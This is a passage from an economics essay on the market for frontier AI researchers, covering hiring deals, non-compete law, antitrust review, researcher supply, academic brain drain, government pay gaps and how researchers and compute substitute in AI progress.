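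Licence-and-hire deals should have one advantage over the acquisitions Kim studied, because each person can refuse the offer. However, Kim (2024), in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found that the gap in departures between acquired workers and ordinary hires was smaller when the founders stayed with the team and when the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive along with its researchers, but Poolside's founders are staying behind. If all 109 people accept Nvidia's offers and then leave at the rate of Kim's acquired workers, 37 will go in the first year, compared with 13 at the rate of his ordinary hires.

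### Can a lab stop its researchers from leaving?

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have their headquarters, has voided almost all such clauses since 1872. One exception covers people who sell a business. If Google had bought Character.AI outright, it might have been able to stop Shazeer from competing for a few years. A licence-and-hire deal makes that harder because the founders don't sell the company. A buyer that avoids a merger review this way may therefore also give up its best legal means of keeping them.

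British courts enforce non-compete clauses if they are reasonable. Employers can also use long notice periods, during which the employee stays at home on full pay. DeepMind has kept some researchers out of rival labs for six to twelve months. If knowledge of the latest methods loses half its value every six months, a year's wait removes three-quarters of its value to a rival. But the researcher keeps their general skill, and the lab pays a full salary for no work. A researcher with offers in London and San Francisco may also ask for higher pay to accept such a contract.

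Labs can instead pay people to stay, as OpenAI did with bonuses of more than $2 million. Much of this money goes to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose a lab gives $2 million to each of 500 researchers, and the bonus cuts the number who leave that year from 50 to 25. The lab has spent $1 billion to keep 25 more people, or $40 million for each of them.

Rival labs can't solve the problem by agreeing not to hire from each other. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe had such agreements until the US Justice Department took action against them in 2010. The four companies later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees.

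Trade-secret law is the main legal protection left in California. It forbids people from taking confidential code, data or documents to a new employer, but they can take their skill and experience. In 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber, which had bought a startup founded by a former Google engineer. Waymo accused the engineer of downloading about 14,000 confidential files, and Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million. The evidence was unusually good because downloads leave records, but there is no such record when a researcher remembers that an experiment failed.

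The new employer's role can be hard to prove as well. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI engineers to get xAI's secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because xAI had included too little about misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new version. Such suits may still discourage people from copying files, and they make hiring slower and more expensive for the rival.

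### Competition authorities

US authorities have looked into several of these deals. Warren and colleagues list a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an informal inquiry into Amazon's similar deal with Adept, and a Justice Department investigation of Google's deal with Character.AI. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman said it would review such hiring deals more generally. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid a merger review.

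Under a rule that seems well suited to such deals, the authorities must disregard any device that companies use to avoid reporting a merger and judge the transaction by its substance. In a separate letter to Nvidia, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) note that the company was to get "all of Groq's assets", which sounds much more like a purchase than a licence. Nvidia can answer that Groq still exists and can license its technology to anyone. The general test in antitrust law is whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control.

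Even a victory for the government might change little. The Next Web wrote that fines are possible but that the authorities are unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. In 2025 the maximum fine for failing to report a merger was about $53,000 a day, or $19 million a year, which is about 0.1% of a $20 billion deal. Investigations are also slow compared with how often researchers change jobs. Reports of the Character.AI investigation appeared in May 2025. It was still open in February 2026, and by June Shazeer had left Google.

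In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger it could review, but cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. US authorities could follow the same reasoning. They increasingly suspect large companies of buying AI startups to neutralise a competitor, according to *Can Your Deal Withstand Heightened FTC and DOJ “Killer Acquisition” Scrutiny?* (Hoppe, 2026).

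Stricter rules might lead investors to fund fewer new labs, because they get their money back from startups like Poolside partly through these deals. This argument against stricter rules is weaker for Groq, which had other ways to raise money and was one of the few credible challengers to Nvidia in its market.

### Does free movement speed up the whole field?

When a researcher leaves a lab, the rest of the field may gain what the lab loses. Ronald Gilson made this argument about an earlier industry in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). Silicon Valley and the area around Route 128, near Boston, were both centres of the computer industry in the 1970s, but Silicon Valley then pulled ahead. Gilson attributed much of the difference to the law. Massachusetts enforced non-compete clauses and California didn't, so Californian engineers could take what they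 knew from one company to the next. All the companies there benefited from this exchange of knowledge, though each would have preferred to keep its own staff.

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, tested part of this with patents. A patent cites the earlier inventions it builds on, so citations roughly record where ideas travel. Almeida and Kogut tracked citations to important semiconductor patents and the careers of the engineers who held those patents. Ideas stayed unusually local in Silicon Valley, and engineers who changed companies helped spread them there.

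That supports Gilson's account of how knowledge spreads, but doesn't show that the law was the cause. Better evidence comes from Michigan, which began enforcing non-compete clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, found that job changes among inventors there then fell by about 8% relative to states that still banned the clauses. The law therefore affects movement, but less than the contrast between California and Massachusetts might suggest.

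The usual objection is that free movement makes companies less willing to train people. Suppose a lab lets an inexperienced researcher run a large experiment, and the mistakes waste $5 million of compute. The researcher is now worth an extra $4 million a year to any lab. If rivals can bid at once, the lab has to raise the researcher's pay by the full $4 million and never recovers the cost. If unvested shares keep the researcher there for two years without a raise, the lab gets back $8 million. Evan Starr's *Consider This* (2019) supports the objection. Starr found that workers in American states with average enforcement of non-compete clauses got about 14% more training than workers in states with no enforcement, but earned about 4% less.

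Whether the field gains overall when researchers move between labs depends on how much the labs would discover with and without that movement. Suppose ten labs each find one useful method a year. If nobody moves, each lab can use only its own method, but if people move freely and the methods spread, each can use all ten. Free movement would then leave labs worse off only if it led them to cut their research by more than 90%. The example exaggerates the benefit, because real labs often discover the same things independently and also learn from published papers and models. If all ten labs would have found the same method anyway, movement only helps them get it sooner.

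The frontier labs have shown little sign of cutting research because their people might leave. They greatly increased their spending in the same years that researchers were moving between them. Free movement has probably sped up the field, and the effect is likely to be largest for methods that labs keep secret, since a rival can learn those only by rediscovering them or hiring someone who knows them. As labs publish less, each researcher who changes jobs brings more knowledge that the new employer couldn't have found in published papers.

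## Does high pay create more AI researchers, or only move them?

When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, the total number of AI researchers stays the same. High pay adds people to the field only if it attracts some who would otherwise have done something else, and that takes time. Within a year or two, labs can hire only people who already have most of the skills. Over a decade, students can choose different degrees, scientists in other fields can retrain, and governments can let in more foreigners.

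### When the number of researchers is fixed

Total spending on researchers, *E*, equals their number, *N*, multiplied by their average pay, *w*:

*E* = *N* × *w*

Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on economic growth, used this equation to criticise American research policy. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (2001), he argued that the government had spent two decades subsidising companies' research without asking whether there were more scientists for them to hire. If the total number of scientists is fixed, a grant can help one company recruit more of them but can't increase the number employed across all companies, so the whole subsidy turns into higher pay.

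Economists measure how strongly supply responds to pay with an elasticity, ε, roughly the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%. If the number of researchers is proportional to pay raised to the power ε, doubling total spending on pay multiplies pay per researcher by 2^(1/(1+ε)) and the number of researchers by 2^(ε/(1+ε)). In the table, companies start with 1,000 researchers earning $1 million each, then double their spending from $1 billion to $2 billion.

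| Elasticity of supply | Researchers | Average pay | Share of the extra $1 billion spent on raises for the first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 1,000 | $2 million | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1,260 | $1.59 million | 59% |
| 1 | 1,414 | $1.41 million | 41% |
| 3 | 1,682 | $1.19 million | 19% |

Even with an elasticity of 1, doubling total spending on pay adds only 41% more researchers. The table also assumes that the newcomers are as good as the first 1,000, which is optimistic for a job that depends so much on experience.

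Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in American wage data. During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% relative to the size of the economy. Romer quotes Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about the study, points out that mining, civil and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, got no such raise. That makes it more likely that the defence money was the cause. If total spending on physicists also grew by 11%, more than half of the increase went into higher pay.

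Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30–50% too high. He also found that companies that received no government money had to pay the higher wages too. Universities and small startups are in that position now, because they hire from the same group of people as Meta and OpenAI.

But Goolsbee's result is weak evidence about the long run, because a student who chose physics in 1980 for the new defence jobs would only just have graduated by 1984. It also applies better to salaries than to AI budgets as a whole. Romer dismissed the objection that extra money could buy equipment instead of people, partly because equipment made up only 5–7% of university research spending. Frontier labs spend far more on compute than on salaries, so a bigger budget can buy them more research even if the number of researchers stays the same.

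### Which companies get the people who move?

If the number of researchers can't grow much in the short run, higher pay mainly changes who employs them. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked moves between companies from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million job records. They looked for workers who left an AI job at one listed company and joined another in the same region (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia).

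AI hiring became more concentrated. Among companies that hired at least one AI worker, the top tenth accounted for 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. In other kinds of work, the top tenth accounted for about 83% of hires throughout the period, so AI hiring was becoming more like other hiring.

The leading companies in AI hiring also changed more often than those in other fields. Li and colleagues ranked companies by a measure that gives extra credit for hiring from other sought-after employers. In the United States, 72.6% of companies in the top tenth for AI hiring stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% for other work. In Europe the figures were 66.9% and 91.0%. A company that was behind in AI hiring therefore had a fair chance of replacing a leader.

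The data end in 2022, before the current boom, and leave out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed. The definition of an AI job is broad enough to include robotics and automation, and Walmart and General Motors were among the ten leading American companies. Li and colleagues counted only people leaving an AI job, which excludes graduates and retrained physicists, so the study doesn't show whether the total number of AI workers was growing.

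It does suggest why a company might pay heavily to hire workers from other companies. Companies that rose sharply in the ranking were later worth about 10% more than similar companies that hadn't. Li and colleagues warn that good prospects may have attracted both the workers and the investors. Even if the hiring caused the gain, some of it could have come at the expense of the companies that lost the workers.

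Hiring could even reduce research. *Gotta Catch ’Em All*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes a working paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian, who argue that large companies sometimes keep top researchers idle so that rivals can't use them. It also cites Ronald Coase's complaint that economists blame monopoly for any business practice they don't understand. A lab that paid someone $75 million a year to do nothing would have to gain a great deal from a rival's loss, so the practice is probably rare among the highest-paid researchers.

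### Where do new researchers come from?

Romer doubted that American universities would produce many more scientists even if pay rose. The share of American workers employed as scientists and engineers in research grew from about 0.3% in 1950 to 0.8% in the late 1960s, then stopped growing, although employers' demand for skilled people kept rising. Among white students, 21% of university entrants intended to study natural science or engineering, but only 13% of graduates had degrees in them.

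Romer partly blamed the way universities work. A university with a fixed number of professors in each department can't easily move places from history to engineering, and science departments can limit their teaching load by marking strictly. In one comparison of second-level courses at selective universities, 54% of mathematics students got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English. Students also knew little about pay. When Romer's assistant sent 60 requests for information to leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, none of the replies included graduates' salaries. AI students surely know more about pay now that newspapers report the largest offers, but universities still have to find teachers and places for them.

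Foreign students responded much more strongly. Between 1986 and 1995, American universities increased the number of science and engineering doctorates they awarded each year from about 12,500 to 19,000. Foreigners earned 4,500 of the extra 6,500. The United States increased its supply of researchers mostly by bringing in people from abroad, which depends on visas as well as wages.

The same is true of AI today. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, counts authors at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Carnegie used AI tools to trace the education and employers of more than 10,000 of them, and treated the country where each person earned their first degree as their country of origin.

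| Share of top AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Staying in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 57% | 69% |

China now trains more than half of these researchers and keeps more of them than it used to. If it had kept only 57% of them in 2025, as it did in 2022, another 7% of the world total would have worked abroad. If they had all gone to the United States, the American share would have been about 41% and the Chinese share about 34%, the reverse of the actual figures. Carnegie says the likely reasons for the change are more AI jobs in China and tighter American visa rules for Chinese graduate students, but the count doesn't show how much each contributed.

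The United States still attracts far more AI researchers than it loses. In Carnegie's sample, it gained 2,145 through migration, while China lost 1,729. For each person with an American degree who worked in China, 30 with Chinese degrees worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

NeurIPS authors are an imperfect stand-in for frontier researchers. Labs that keep their methods secret publish less, so the count misses many of their highest-paid researchers. Google employed the most NeurIPS authors in 2022, and Peking University did in 2025. Google DeepMind's stricter publication rules may explain some of that change. Carnegie's 2022 sample was also much smaller, so small differences between the two years may be due to chance.

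*“Sharp” Fall in Research Mobility Between EU, US and China* (Asaf, 2026) describes similar evidence on migration from a European Commission report that covers researchers in all fields. The report found that 45% fewer researchers moved from the European Union to the United States in 2025 than in 2023, and that more Chinese researchers were choosing Europe over the United States for the first time.

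Easier visas might bring American labs more good researchers than further raises would, because a lab can't issue a visa to someone it wants to hire, however much it offers to pay. Like high pay, migration mostly moves researchers around rather than adding to the world's total, although a researcher may achieve more in a country with more chips.

### What happens when professors leave?

Universities train the next generation of researchers, so a lab that hires a professor may add to AI research today but reduce the supply of researchers later. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census data on jobs and pay for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Adjusted for inflation, pay for the best-paid 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million by the end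 of the period. For the best-paid 1% in universities, it rose only from $301,000 to $392,000.

Researchers who moved to industry for good then published 65% fewer papers a year, according to a summary of *Attention (and Money) Is All You Need*. They produced more than six times as many patents, though from a low base. Young researchers accounted for most of the growth in moves. According to another account of the study, people under 40 were about six times as likely to leave as older colleagues, and around 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

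The best evidence on what students lose when AI professors leave comes from Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*. They found 211 AI professors who left North American universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018, 149 for jobs in industry and 62 to start companies. When departures of tenured professors were one standard deviation higher four to six years before students graduated, about 5% fewer students from the same university founded AI startups. Those who did raised about 20% ($1.66 million) less early funding.

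The professors do not seem to have simply taken their best students with them. That would have made departures shortly before graduation matter most, but Gofman and Jin found no effect from departures one to three years before it. They also found no effect on other kinds of software startups, so a general decline at the affected universities is unlikely to be the cause. The universities did not attract fewer doctoral students with prestigious fellowships either. The remaining explanation is that students learned less about AI when nobody was there to teach the newest methods. The effect was strongest for professors of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models.

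The study measures startups, so it would miss students who became good researchers at a lab instead of founding a company. It also covers a period when professors could much more easily get enough computing power for their work. Today a doctoral student may learn more about training large models from a former professor at Anthropic than from a professor still at a university, if the student can get a position there.

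Professors continued to leave in 2026. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* names several whose moves The Information had reported. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on sabbatical. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply and that he expected most colleagues on such leave to stay in industry. He said it would be very hard to return to working with poorly equipped students after using a company's computing power.

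Labs now hire from other departments too. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, of the University of Toronto, announced he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May to study AI's effect on jobs. The dean of Stanford's business school said she worried about losing faculty to AI labs, according to *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026). One of the two professors away this year is Chad Jones. Romer had used Jones's count of American research workers to show that supply had stopped growing.

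Universities could let professors split their time between teaching and a company. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), a New York University academic said such joint posts had become rarer because companies were offering millions for full-time work, though other professors had seen no change. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier advise universities not to compete on pay, which seems right because they would lose. Computing power shared by several universities might keep more professors than raises would for the same money, because it would help everyone who stays.

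### Can governments hire the people they need?

Governments need researchers who can test frontier models and judge what companies tell them. Universities used to supply many of these independent experts. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warn that as colleagues leave for the labs, society may lose the knowledge it needs to govern what the labs build. They also point out that lab staff work with models months ahead of anything the public can use, so experts outside the labs fall behind.

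The pay gap is large even before counting shares. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base salaries for senior technical jobs at the EU AI Office, which enforces European rules on the most capable models, with those at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests such models for the British government, and the evaluation group METR.

| Employer | Yearly base salary |
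|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000, and over $724,000 for some jobs |

The figures for the two public bodies come mainly from official pay scales, while those for the companies come from employees' reports on salary websites, which are less reliable. EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries, so the difference in take-home pay is smaller than the difference shown in the table. But the lowest salary at the British institute, which is also a public body, is higher than the AI Office's highest.

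Raising pay at the AI Office would be cheap by industry standards. The experts who led the drafting of Europe's code of practice for these models wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. Paying each of them at the middle of the companies' range rather than the EU's would cost an extra $25 million a year, a third of the yearly cost of one $300 million pay package. The main obstacle is the European Commission's pay and hiring rules. Gardhouse and colleagues also describe slow recruitment and pressure to balance staff numbers across member states.

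Governments can offer researchers things they value other than pay. The UK AI Security Institute has priority access to national supercomputers, while it is unclear where the EU AI Office will get its computing power. Someone who cares about safety might accept a lower salary at the institute for the chance to test every major lab's models, as long as the institute has enough chips to run the tests. Higher public pay would still mostly move existing researchers into government from METR, universities and labs, which is its purpose.

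### How much talent is left outside the labs?

AI labs and governments could hire capable researchers without taking them from each other if many worked in ordinary companies. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for such researchers in 403 consulting firms that offered machine-learning services and together employed about 3.27 million people. They rated 585 LinkedIn profiles by hand, then used keywords and language models to estimate how many employees at each firm had strong machine-learning research skills. Their central estimate was 1,121 in total, or about one employee in 2,900, with an 80% chance that the true number lay between 252 and 3,165.

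That is about 5% of the 20,900 research and engineering staff that Zeki Data counted at ten AI companies. The estimate is very uncertain. On the hand-rated profiles, the method wrongly accepted 7.4% of people without the skills, and that rate would mean around 240,000 wrong acceptances among 3.27 million people. Schons and colleagues correct for these errors, but the result then depends heavily on how rare they assume good researchers to be. The method can also miss many researchers. When they tried it on Anthropic, it found nine among 2,000 employees.

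A practical test was more encouraging. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, received 20 applications and invited eight teams to a three-day trial. Each team had to extend an existing program with a new method for removing knowledge from a language model. Five of the eight earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical safety work, and three of those scored above 90%. Two teams worked for free, and the others charged $45 to $350 an hour. At $350 an hour, a person working 2,000 hours a year would cost $700,000, less than 1% of the yearly cost of a $300 million package.

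So some capable people do work elsewhere, at much lower prices. But even the good firms wanted a senior researcher from outside to set the direction. These firms could carry out a well-defined project, but the labs pay most for people who can decide which projects are worth doing. Hiring consultants would help a lab or a government that already has such people and needs more staff to carry out the work.

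### Does high pay attract new people?

Defenders of high pay can reply that students, physicists and mathematicians notice it too, so the supply of researchers won't stay fixed for long. Romer's own argument about totals supports them. If the labs only hired from each other, they couldn't all grow. By Zeki's estimates, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all added researchers since 2022, so most of the new people must have come from somewhere else.

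Many came from closely related jobs. Stanford's AI Index, which 宁明亮Seerning cites, shows that about 41% of new doctoral graduates in AI went into industry in 2011 and 71% in 2022. That shift gives the labs more researchers without increasing the total number of AI researchers. Hiring a mathematician like Tsimerman does increase the total, but takes a researcher away from mathematics. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the person would have discovered otherwise, and the labs don't compensate anyone for the lost discoveries.

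Students are the only source of AI researchers that doesn't take them from other work, and their response to the current boom has barely had time to appear. Nearly all the NeurIPS authors of 2025 must have started their first degrees before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the growth in Chinese graduates can't be a reaction to the offers of 2025. Romer estimates that a doctorate takes four to eight years, so a student who started one in autumn 2025 after reading about Meta's offers will finish between 2029 and 2033. The response could be large by then because AI pay is so widely known, but the jobs may be very different.

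More graduates also won't necessarily mean more people who can lead a large training run. Suppose ten labs each carry out two such runs a year, and each run has room for ten newcomers to learn on the job. The field then gains 200 experienced people a year, whether 2,000 or 20,000 apply. Higher pay may improve the quality of those 200. To train more people, the labs would have to carry out more runs or trust more beginners with each one, and a beginner's mistake on a run that size can cost millions of dollars.

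## How much of AI progress comes from researchers and how much from computing power?

A lab that is short of either experienced researchers or chips can still add more of the other. How much this helps depends on how well one can replace the other. Economists study this with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs.

### Ten times as many researchers

A common production function with two inputs is

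*Y* = [*aC*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*)

Here *Y* is the amount of research a lab gets done, *C* is the compute it uses for research, and *L* is the number of researchers, all equally good. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to researchers. *r*, which can't be above 1, sets how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Economists usually convert *r* into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − *r*). If σ is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use about 2% more compute per researcher.

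Researchers and compute are complements when σ is below 1, so a shortage of either holds back the other, and substitutes when σ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, *r* is zero and the formula becomes *C*^*a* × *L*^(1−*a*).

Suppose that *a* is 0.5 and that a lab starts with one unit of each input, so *Y* is 1. It then hires ten times as many researchers but gets no more chips. If σ is 0.5, *r* is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. The table gives the other cases.

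| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

A lab can rarely add researchers and computing power at the same speed. Meta hired its well-known recruits within a few months in 2025, but a large data centre usually takes more than a year to build. If the elasticity is 0.5, the lab gains little from hiring while it waits for a data centre, because the new people need the same chips as the existing staff. Hiring any number of people could at most double its output, so it would do better to rent chips, even at a high price. If the elasticity is 2, it should hire, because more careful experiments can make up for missing chips. If it is 1, hiring always helps, but the lab needs ten times as many people for each further 3.2-fold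 gain in output.

Because *a* is 0.5, the same figures apply to a lab that gets ten times the chips and keeps the same staff. One more researcher is then worth 100 times as much compute as before if the elasticity is 0.5, 10 times as much if it is 1, and about 3 times as much if it is 2. So a fast-growing supply of chips raises the value of researchers in every case, but most when chips can't easily replace them.

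Doubling research also less than doubles progress, because people working at the same time repeat each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) corrects for this in a standard way, by raising research output to a power λ below 1. If λ were 0.5 and the elasticity were 1, the lab with ten times the researchers would progress 1.8 times as fast instead of 3.2 times.

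### Two opposite estimates

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate this elasticity for frontier labs. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether a shortage of compute could stop AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, but their data describe human researchers. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year, drawn from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from the data company PitchBook, pay from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites, and the price of compute from the cost of renting chips.

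If a lab chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, then

ln(*C*/*L*) = σ × ln(*w*/*p*) + a constant

where *w* is a researcher's pay, *p* is the price of a unit of compute, and ln is the natural logarithm. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate σ from how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to pay. They got 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes.

A lab with a bigger model may need bigger experiments, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. In a second version, they therefore replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the lab's best models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless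 without extra experiments.

The answers differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the best models need a hundred times more of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. In the first version, labs bought far more compute as its price fell, so they seem to have replaced people with it. In the second, labs kept paying for large experiments as their price rose, so they seem to have had no substitute for them.

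The second result depends heavily on one assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of full-size experiments each lab could run, which is one of the things they are trying to measure. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Epoch AI has since estimated that final training runs used only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would make the ratio about nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect either estimate if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

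The first result also depends on the choice of data and method. The estimate falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute, which would make researchers and compute weak complements. The second version gives a figure close to zero or below it in every check. Both versions include salespeople and managers in their staff numbers and use only 27 observations from four companies.

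Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The best test would be for a lab to randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

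The survey might not distinguish well between different elasticities. With *a* at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1, and by 46% if it is 2. Few managers could judge their team's progress that precisely. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the cases better, but managers would be guessing about something they have never seen.

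### What the labs spend their money on

How labs divide their spending is another clue to how easily compute can replace researchers. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a lab will spend a larger share of its money on compute if the two are substitutes and a smaller share if they are complements. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, the shares don't change.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier and colleagues, 2024) has the best historical figures, covering OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. Cottier and colleagues counted compute for experiments as well as for the final training run, and spread the cost of chips over their working life. Research and engineering staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model, or 21–33% excluding their equity. Gemini Ultra had the highest figure, which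 they consider unusual.

The staff share hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the cost of hardware rose from $4 million to $90 million. Hardware cost per contributor roughly doubled, from $160,000 to about $317,000.

Epoch AI has also broken down spending at three companies using more recent figures. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from documents the companies published before listing their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections. They combine staff with other costs, so Anthropic's staff share must be lower than the table shows.

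| Company and period | Research compute | Staff | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | under $2.9 billion | under 41% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |

Anthropic's figures for the third quarter of 2026 give a similar result. It spent $1.7 billion on employees and nearly $10 billion on compute. If half the compute spending went to research, employees made up about 25% of the combined spending on staff and research compute.

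Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates fits these shares well. Suppose staff start at 30% of research spending. If their pay then rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, the staff share would fall to about 1% with an elasticity of 2.58. In the second version, if a full-size experiment became ten times more expensive relative to pay, the share would fall to about 4% with an elasticity of zero. The actual share seems to have stayed between a fifth and a half while research budgets grew more than a hundredfold, which suggests an elasticity not far from 1. This is only a rough check, since it compares different companies and the newer figures include staff who do no research.

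Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab has chosen its mix of staff and compute well, the share of spending on an input equals the percentage by which output rises when the lab gets 1% more of that input. With a staff share of 30%, 1% more researchers would therefore produce about 0.3% more research. The weight on compute in the first example should then be 0.7, not 0.5, and ten times the researchers would multiply output by 1.4, 2.0 or 2.7 at the three elasticities, instead of 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3.

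If the staff share stays constant, spending on staff must grow as fast as spending on research compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, by Epoch AI's count. If spending on research compute also triples and the number of researchers only doubles, staff spending per researcher rises by half in one year.

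### Most research compute goes to experiments

The division between researchers and compute is also less clear than in the accounts, because researchers use most of a lab's research compute themselves. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. To find out how much of the $5 billion went into finished models, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for each model OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

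Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending, or about $480 million. The other $4.5 billion went to trying out ideas, preparing for the big runs, and training models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took a larger share at two companies that spent far less on research compute, with 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's total would reach about $9 billion in 2025.

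Someone who chooses experiments badly can therefore waste far more than their salary, which supports the reasoning behind the break-even calculation. A company also can't get research results just by buying chips, because nine-tenths of the chips would sit idle until someone decided what to try.

### Which discoveries made training cheaper?

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated its speed from hundreds of published models. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), those results imply that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The compute used for training grew roughly ten-million-fold over about the same period.

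Because these gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. By that measure, better methods account for about 38% of progress and more training compute for 62%. But better methods came from experiments, which use compute, as well as from people. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff and experimental compute have both been growing about threefold a year. If a third of research spending goes to staff, growth in the number of researchers accounts for a third of the 38%, or about 13% of all progress, and growth in compute accounts for the other 87%.

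This treats all researchers as equally good, so the inventor of a revolutionary method gets the same credit as a colleague who found nothing. It also gives only the effect of adding researchers to those already working. A lab with no researchers would make no progress, however many chips it had.

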